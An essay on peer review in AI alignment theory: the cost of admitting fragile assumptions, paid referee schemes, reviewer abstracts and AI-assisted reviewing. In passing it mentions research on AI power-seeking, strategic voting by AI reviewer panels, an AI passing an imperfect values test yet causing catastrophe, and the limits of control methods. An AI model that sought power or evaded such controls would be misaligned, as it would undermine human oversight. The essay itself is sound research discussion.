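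When respondents gave the first rating, they knew only that X had published, which is roughly what readers know about a silent author. The public still preferred the X who disclosed a failure. The first description doesn't say that X followed up, but respondents rated X much lower once they read that X hadn't, as the last row shows. People may overlook an omission, much like the naive receivers in the laboratory games, but punish it when somebody points it out. Respondents may also have assumed at first that a follow-up was coming.

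Each respondent judged several sequels in turn, which makes the admirable answer easy to spot. Another question from the same survey suggests that researchers doubt that being admired helps a scientist's career. It asked respondents to compare a scientist whose results are boring but certain with one whose results are exciting but uncertain. By wide margins, more researchers called the boring scientist the better and more ethical one, but more also thought the exciting scientist was likelier to get a job, keep it and be celebrated. The general public expected the boring scientist to do better at getting and keeping a job. So the people closest to hiring decisions were the ones who saw a gap between what scientists approve of and what they reward. Ebersole and colleagues caution that their researchers were not a representative sample. The survey also recorded beliefs about hiring rather than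 actual hiring decisions.

### From an admitted error to an admitted limit

A theorist who reports that her result is narrow still has a valid proof, so the admission should reflect less badly on her competence than a failed replication does. It may do more harm to the paper, though, because the referee evaluates the finding and has to judge whether it is significant enough to publish. In the survey by Ebersole and colleagues, the researcher who published a failure gained in reputation while the finding lost credibility.

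The timing is also different. In Fetterman and Sassenberg's scenarios, the bad news is already public and the researcher can only choose how to respond. Turner was in that position when Givoli confronted him with the one-way street. An author preparing a submission may be the only person who knows about the weakness, and if she leaves it out, nobody may ever notice. How readers treat a refusal to admit something everyone can see is therefore a poor guide to how they will treat her omission.

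A direct test would be to show referees three versions of the same theory paper: one with no robustness statement, one reporting that the conclusion survives a plausible change, and one reporting that it fails. Comparing the first version with the third would measure the penalty that the interviewed researchers feared. Comparing the first with the second would show whether referees reward a paper for reporting that its conclusion survives. Without that reward, there is little to start the unravelling.

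If scores for the same paper have a standard deviation of one point, such an experiment needs about 63 reviews of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a half-point difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Detecting a quarter-point difference takes about 250. The reviews would also have to cover several papers, since a sentence that seriously undermines one theorem might barely matter to another.

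## Remedies that have been tried, and what they produced

A venue that wants robustness statements can ask referees to write them, or pay people to look for the assumptions a result depends on. Alignment researchers have tried both on a small scale.

### Two rounds of proceedings

ILIAD's organizers began with conventional peer review. About 120 people attended their first conference, in 2024. For the first issue of the *Proceedings of ILIAD*, the organizers asked everyone who submitted a paper to review two others, assigned at random. People often had to review work outside their expertise. The issue contained nine papers and took more than eight months, though the organizers thought it should take two at most. They blamed the delay on their inexperience and the workload. They also had trouble applying a consistent standard, but were satisfied with the overall quality.

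Assigning reviewers at random makes fragile assumptions especially hard to find. A mathematician from a neighbouring field can check whether a proof is valid, but she can't guess which assumption will fail in practice unless she also knows what people want to use the theorem for.

For the 2025 ODYSSEY proceedings, the organizers offered $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one, whether positive or negative. One referee for each accepted paper could earn another $100 by writing a reviewer abstract, a short public summary of the paper and its caveats, to appear beside the author's abstract. With about two and a half reviews per paper at an average of $300 each, plus the reviewer abstract, the total came to roughly $850 a paper.

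The same organizers' later plans for an Alignment Journal report early results. The first reviews arrived promptly, but referees responded more slowly after the conference. This is a drawback for robustness because authors answer questions like "What if the human makes mistakes?" at this later stage. The organizers couldn't tell whether the payments or the conference deadline had made the first reviews prompt. They had not yet sent the money or asked participants what they thought of it.

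A reviewer abstract lets the referee, rather than the author, disclose that a result is fragile. An author who reports that her theorem fails under a small change may lose a referee's goodwill, but a referee who reports it is paid the same $100 as for a kinder abstract. The suggested length is 150 to 500 words, which is longer than a typical Limitations section in natural language processing. Under the instructions, referees should include caveats where appropriate and describe a deficiency explicitly instead of calling something weak.

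### What referees added to three abstracts

The organizers published three of these abstracts next to the authors' versions. The most useful pair here is for Abram Demski's paper on updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before learning anything about its situation. Demski asks when such an agent would prefer to keep deciding this way rather than rewrite itself to decide differently.

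Demski writes in his abstract that earlier proofs on this question were not entirely satisfying because of "their reliance on strong assumptions", and presents his paper as a new attempt. Daniel Herrmann, who wrote the reviewer abstract, warns that the new theorems also "rely on strong assumptions that require careful scrutiny." A reader who saw only Demski's abstract could easily conclude that the theorems need only weak assumptions.

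Herrmann describes one theorem showing that in certain decision problems the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, as long as it trusts itself to follow its own advice. Another gives conditions under which that trust justifies itself. The framework assumes that different instances of the agent can recognize one another and coordinate, an assumption Herrmann calls nontrivial. He also credits Demski with being open about having tailored the framework to this one decision theory. His last paragraph is over 200 words long and consists mostly of such caveats.

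This clearly improves on the author's abstract, but it still isn't a robustness statement. Herrmann names an assumption and calls it strong without saying what happens if instances of the agent recognize one another only 95 per cent of the time.

In another pair, the abstract is more precise than the referee's description. The paper concerns whether the outputs of large neural networks with random settings are nearly independent of one another. According to the abstract, they are *exactly when* the network's activation function, the rule each unit applies to its input, is nonlinear and averages zero over a bell-shaped distribution of inputs. The abstract also notes that a common rule called ReLU doesn't qualify unless it is shifted. (ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero, so its average is about 0.4, and subtracting 0.4 makes the average zero.) The referee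 writes only that independence holds *whenever* the average is zero, and omits that it fails otherwise.

| Subject of the paper | In the authors' abstract | Added by the referee | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updateless decision theory | Earlier proofs relied on strong assumptions | These do too, and instances of the agent must recognize one another | What happens if they sometimes fail to |
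| Random neural networks | The exact condition, with an example that violates it | The result is a fairly simple extension of known work | How dependent the outputs become if the average is slightly off zero |
| How general abilities emerge as models grow | The model uses its limited capacity optimally | Nothing in the model learns, and realistic parameter values are unknown | Whether abilities still emerge abruptly if capacity is used less than optimally |

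The organizers chose these examples to show what a reviewer abstract can do, so a typical one may be less informative. The organizers also had no comparison group, and an ordinary referee might have persuaded Demski to put the same caveats in his own abstract. Nobody has tested whether people who read the reviewer abstract apply the theorems more accurately.

Authors can in effect veto the text by withdrawing their paper if they can't persuade the referee or editor to change it. The organizers had worried about conflict over the wording, but there was very little. The referees may have been fair, or they may have avoided sentences that authors would fight. If authors withdrew papers with fragile results, the published abstracts would give too favourable a picture of the field.

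### A journal for alignment theory

The organizers wanted a permanent journal partly because they thought every existing venue served alignment badly. They describe traditional journals as slow, expensive and often unfamiliar with the field's problems. They think machine learning conferences overvalue short-term capability gains and draw on a restricted pool of rushed, weakly motivated referees. They say workshops filter papers poorly and don't formally publish them, while forums can scrutinize a few papers deeply but often provide no expert review for "anything but the very most popular work".

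The people who make this diagnosis have an interest in it, since it supports their own project. But their last point fits the history of the off-switch game, which researchers tested repeatedly while leaving most other models untested. A journal would give each accepted paper at least a couple of careful readers, however obscure its subject.

Several of the Alignment Journal's rules concern robustness. To count as correct, a paper must present its caveats as prominently as their seriousness warrants, for example in the abstract. The off-switch paper, which analyses human error only in the body, might have had to change under this rule. The editors also ask for counterexamples to claimed guarantees, refutations of published results, and attempts at formalization that failed for a reason the author can explain. They don't require strict novelty.

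They require a paper to be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. A counterexample to a famous theorem could meet that standard, but a short calculation showing that a little-known theorem tolerates a 10 per cent error rate probably could not.

The founders plan to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 for a review. One schedule they have proposed works like this:

- A referee earns $100 plus $20 for each page, not counting appendices.
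- The editor doubles this amount for an excellent review.
- The referee earns another $100 for each week she beats a four-week deadline.
- Writing the reviewer abstract adds $300.

A standard review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600, and an excellent one delivered two weeks early, with the abstract, would earn $1,500. The founders consider an average of about $3,000 a paper reasonable because it would add 1.5 to 6 per cent to the cost of producing a typical American research paper, which they put at $50,000 to $200,000.

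Leaving appendices out of the page count that sets referees' pay could matter a great deal for fragility. A referee would earn $280 before bonuses for the nine pages of Turner's power-seeking paper, whether or not she opened the appendices where he and his colleagues showed power-seeking results reversing. The founders say they can adjust the page count for long appendices if necessary. The doubled rate might also reward a referee who reads them, if the editor notices that she did.

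The journal will keep referees anonymous during review and publish their names by default after acceptance. The discussion will stay confidential. This protects a junior referee who finds a flaw in a senior researcher's theorem, but unlike the NeurIPS process, it also hides the exchange from readers. If an author replies with a good robustness analysis, readers will see it only if someone adds it to the paper or the reviewer abstract.

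*The Alignment Journal* at first invited selected authors to submit. On 22 October 2026, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in the journal that anyone could submit. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper, is one of its eight senior editors. At the time of the announcement, the journal's homepage listed four papers under review and none as published.

Those four submissions suggest that the journal attracts authors who care about assumptions. One extends a theorem that any sufficiently general and nearly optimal agent must contain a model of its surroundings. An outsider could reconstruct this model by questioning the agent. The original theorem assumed that the agent never acts at random and sees everything relevant, and the new authors claim to have removed both assumptions. Another paper gives conditions under which an AI that satisfies an imperfect test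 of its values would still cause a catastrophe. A third reviews proposed methods of controlling superintelligent AI, focusing on their limitations.

The fourth paper includes a fragility statement in its abstract. The paper describes a panel of AI reviewers that vote on whether another AI may act. Under certain conditions, requiring unanimous approval is safe even if the reviewers vote strategically. If the rule tolerates some disapproval, strategic voting can lead to unsafe outcomes "even when reviewers are individually aligned". All of these are authors' claims that referees had not yet assessed. The journal had only three of the nine referees it needed for the four papers, though the call for submissions was brand new.

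### Machines as a first reader

Software might find some fragile assumptions before a human referee reads a paper. The Alignment Journal plans to let authors and referees use language models freely. Its founders are building a system that flags errors an editor can check, and they expect to buy specialized AI reports for about $30 each. Referees would see these reports only after filing their own, so that the AI doesn't influence what they look for.

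The founders base these plans partly on trials at large conferences outside alignment theory. The organizers of AAAI-26, a general AI conference, gave an AI review to all 22,977 papers that reached full review. Survey respondents rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine measures of quality. The gaps were especially large for finding technical errors and raising points nobody had considered. Just under half of the referees said the AI missed things a human would catch, and only 13.8 per cent said it had changed their evaluation. The AI also tended to nitpick and was weak at judging significance.

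Gary King and Steven Worthington at Harvard make a bolder claim, reported in Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*. They compared 134 reviews by paid human referees with AI reviews of the same papers. Another AI model preferred the AI review every time. Three former journal editors judged ten of the pairs and preferred the AI review 87 per cent of the time, or 26 judgements out of 30 if each editor judged all ten. Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, thought the study didn't substantiate its headline claims.

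None of this shows that an AI reviewer can tell which assumption a theorem depends on. But searching for counterexamples suits a machine, because a person can check a counterexample far more easily than find one. A reader can verify the file-deletion example by averaging a few numbers. If an AI reviewer finds no counterexample, though, the referee can't tell whether the theorem is robust or the search was poor.

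*AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors* (Jackson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) explains that two biomedical journals prohibit referees from using AI, mainly because manuscripts are confidential and uploading one would share its contents. This objection is weaker at the Alignment Journal, which requires authors to post a preprint before they submit. Anyone can then give the paper to an AI, and its author can do so before a referee sees it.

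### Rewarding people who test published results

Refereeing reaches a paper once, near the start of its life. Other remedies reward people for testing it later.

The simplest remedy is a dedicated post, such as Freedman and Gleave's on the off-switch game, which weakened several assumptions. Rederiving a theorem unchanged would catch mistakes such as the swapped probability in the theorem by Wängberg and colleagues, but it wouldn't show how much the human can err before the result fails. Posting takes little effort and needs nobody's permission, but it doesn't reward a researcher whose employer counts only formal publications.

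Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues addressed that problem in 2025 by proposing that machine learning conferences open a separate track for refutations and critiques. A researcher who exposed a flaw in a published paper could then earn the same kind of credit as the paper's authors. The Negative Results category at NeurIPS is a partial step, but it is only a label for papers in the main track. Even a separate track would suit alignment theory imperfectly. The one-way street explains what Turner's theorem covers, but it doesn't refute the theorem, which never applied to it, so a referee looking for refutations might reject it.

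*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal founded in 2022, instead weakens the incentive to overstate. Its referees ask whether accurate, convincing and clear evidence supports a paper's claims, and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested in the findings. The paper doesn't have to be novel or important beyond that. An author who narrows a claim to match her proof therefore improves her chances of acceptance, whereas at a conference she might worry that the narrower claim would look less significant.

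TMLR's acceptance criteria reward accuracy more than informativeness. A paper could prove that deferring to the human is never worse when the human is rational, and be published there without discussing humans who err. A referee would have grounds to object only if the paper also recommended building real machines that defer.

Cash prizes can pay directly for the search for weaknesses. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered money for strategies that might solve the problem in its *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* report. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, plus 24 smaller ones, for a total of $274,000. The Center published counterexamples to the main types of proposal, so the contest did produce findings about fragility. However, the prizes rewarded proposed strategies, and the Center's own researchers supplied many of the counterexamples.

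In 2025 John Wentworth and David Lorell offered a smaller prize, $500, for proving or disproving a conjecture about "natural latents", which are summaries of what the parts of a system have in common that one can work out from any single part. Later that year, Lorell reported that Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood had shown that a related proof he and Wentworth had published was wrong. He thanked them and posted a new proof using a different measure of error. The correction was prompt and public, but the prize hadn't covered that proof, so the episode provides little evidence about what prizes achieve.

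Small prizes are a weak financial incentive. If someone has a 10 per cent chance of finding a counterexample in 20 hours, a $500 prize pays her $2.50 an hour on average. A prize of this size will mostly attract people who would enjoy the problem anyway, though the prize may direct their attention to it.

Unclaimed prizes are also hard to interpret. Suppose a conjecture has a 50 per cent chance of being false, and anyone who looks for a counterexample has a 10 per cent chance of finding one if it exists. After three failed attempts, the probability that the conjecture is false drops only to 42 per cent. After 30, it is about 4 per cent. People who fail to win seldom announce it, so readers don't know how many have tried. A referee who is paid whether or not she finds a counterexample can report an unsuccessful search.

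A red-team review would pay reviewers a guaranteed fee and specifically instruct them to break the result. The closest precedent concerns an informal argument. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, asked outside reviewers to assess a 2021 report by Joe Carlsmith that divided the case for catastrophe from power-seeking AI into six premises. Many reviewers gave their own probability for each premise, and their overall estimates ranged from a tiny fraction of 1 per cent to over 75 per cent. Readers could see which premises caused the disagreement. Turner's theorems received similar scrutiny only because Givoli did the work uninvited.

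### Objections to paying for scrutiny

All these schemes take time from people who could be proving their own theorems, and few people understand any one area of alignment theory. ILIAD's organizers call researcher time the scarce resource. Paying reviewers might ease the shortage somewhat. The organizers hope it will lead some researchers to specialize more in reviewing, for up to a quarter of their working hours. But some government employees and many foreign students may not accept a fee, so the journal can only offer them a donation to a charity they choose.

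Asking referees to check less would save more time than paying them more. Checking every assumption of a theorem could take weeks, but checking only the one that users are most likely to violate may take an afternoon. If it would take longer, the referee can at least ask the author to state that the effect of violating it is unknown.

Critics might also produce hostile or trivial objections. Zhong (2026), in *Want Better ML Reviews?*, complains of referees who write "no theory" or "needs more experiments" about every submission. In theory papers the equivalent would be "humans aren't rational", which applies to every model in the field and helps nobody. Zhong doubts that polite guidelines will change such behaviour, and proposes a system in which referees earn points for good work. An author could spend 50 points on an extra expert reviewer for a disputed paper. A standard review earns one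 point, so saving 50 would take a lot of refereeing, although bonuses would help and the numbers are only illustrative.

To report a fragility finding, a critic should have to name the change and show what it does to the conclusion. This stricter definition would rule out many trivial objections, such as "humans aren't rational", but still allow "the robot stops deferring once the human errs more than 10 per cent of the time". Authors also need a chance to reply, because even careful critics can misread them, as Daniel Kokotajlo's reviewers did.

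Payment creates its own conflicts of interest. The Alignment Journal's founders warn that editors might pay their friends more, that referees might suspect favourable reviews earn better fees, and that other academics might see the scheme as a way for researchers to pocket charitable money. The Unjournal, which pays people to evaluate research, argues in its guide *Evaluation (refereeing)* that payment can instead reduce the conflicts arguably inherent in unpaid reviewing. An unpaid referee may agree to review a paper because she wants to promote or block that line of research, and a fee attracts people with no such stake.

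How the payment is structured probably matters more than whether there is one. A prize for counterexamples rewards only negative findings, which tempts people to present a contrived case as a serious one. ODYSSEY avoids this by paying flat rates for positive and negative reviews. But the editor still decides which reviews are excellent, and an editor who likes the paper may find praise more insightful than criticism.

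Testing other people's theorems may do little for a career. *The misalignment of incentives in academic publishing and implications for journal reform* (Trueblood, 2025) argues that new ways of publishing succeed only if they fit how universities assign credit, which often depends on prestigious journals and citations. A young researcher might sensibly choose to prove an original theorem rather than write three reviewer abstracts. The Alignment Journal's answer is to let referees sign their abstracts and to publish counterexamples as papers in their own right. Referees signed two of the three ODYSSEY examples, so some do want the credit, but it is too early to know whether employers will give it to them.

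### A statement that a referee could request

A referee doesn't need a new journal or a budget to ask for a robustness statement. She could send the following request with any review of a theory paper:

*Please choose the assumption that users of your theorem are most likely to violate. I will choose another. For each, name a plausible change, state what happens to your conclusion, and explain how you know. If you don't know, say so and describe anything you tried. If a plausible change reverses the conclusion, mention this in the abstract.*

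The referee chooses one of the assumptions because an author choosing for herself may analyse only those that make the result look good. The referee accepts "I don't know" so that the author can answer honestly when the mathematics is too hard. Because the question is about a specific assumption, the author has to answer it even if she has run no checks.

Turner and colleagues could have answered with a short table for the power-seeking theorems. Its last row is a question that neither they nor Givoli raised at the time.

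| Assumption | Plausible change | Effect on the conclusion | How the author knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two choices lead to separate sets of final outcomes | One choice keeps every outcome of the other and adds one | Can reverse. On a one-way street with four stopping places and random rewards, giving up the first is optimal with probability 3/4. | Worked example |
| An agent can be certain of reaching the outcome it aims for | It lands on the wrong one of two outcomes with probability e | Weakens gradually. With three outcomes and uniform random rewards, the larger set is best with probability (2 − e)/3, but the guarantee for every reward function is lost. | Calculation |
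| The agent aims at reward | Training produces an agent that aims at something else | Unknown | Not checked |
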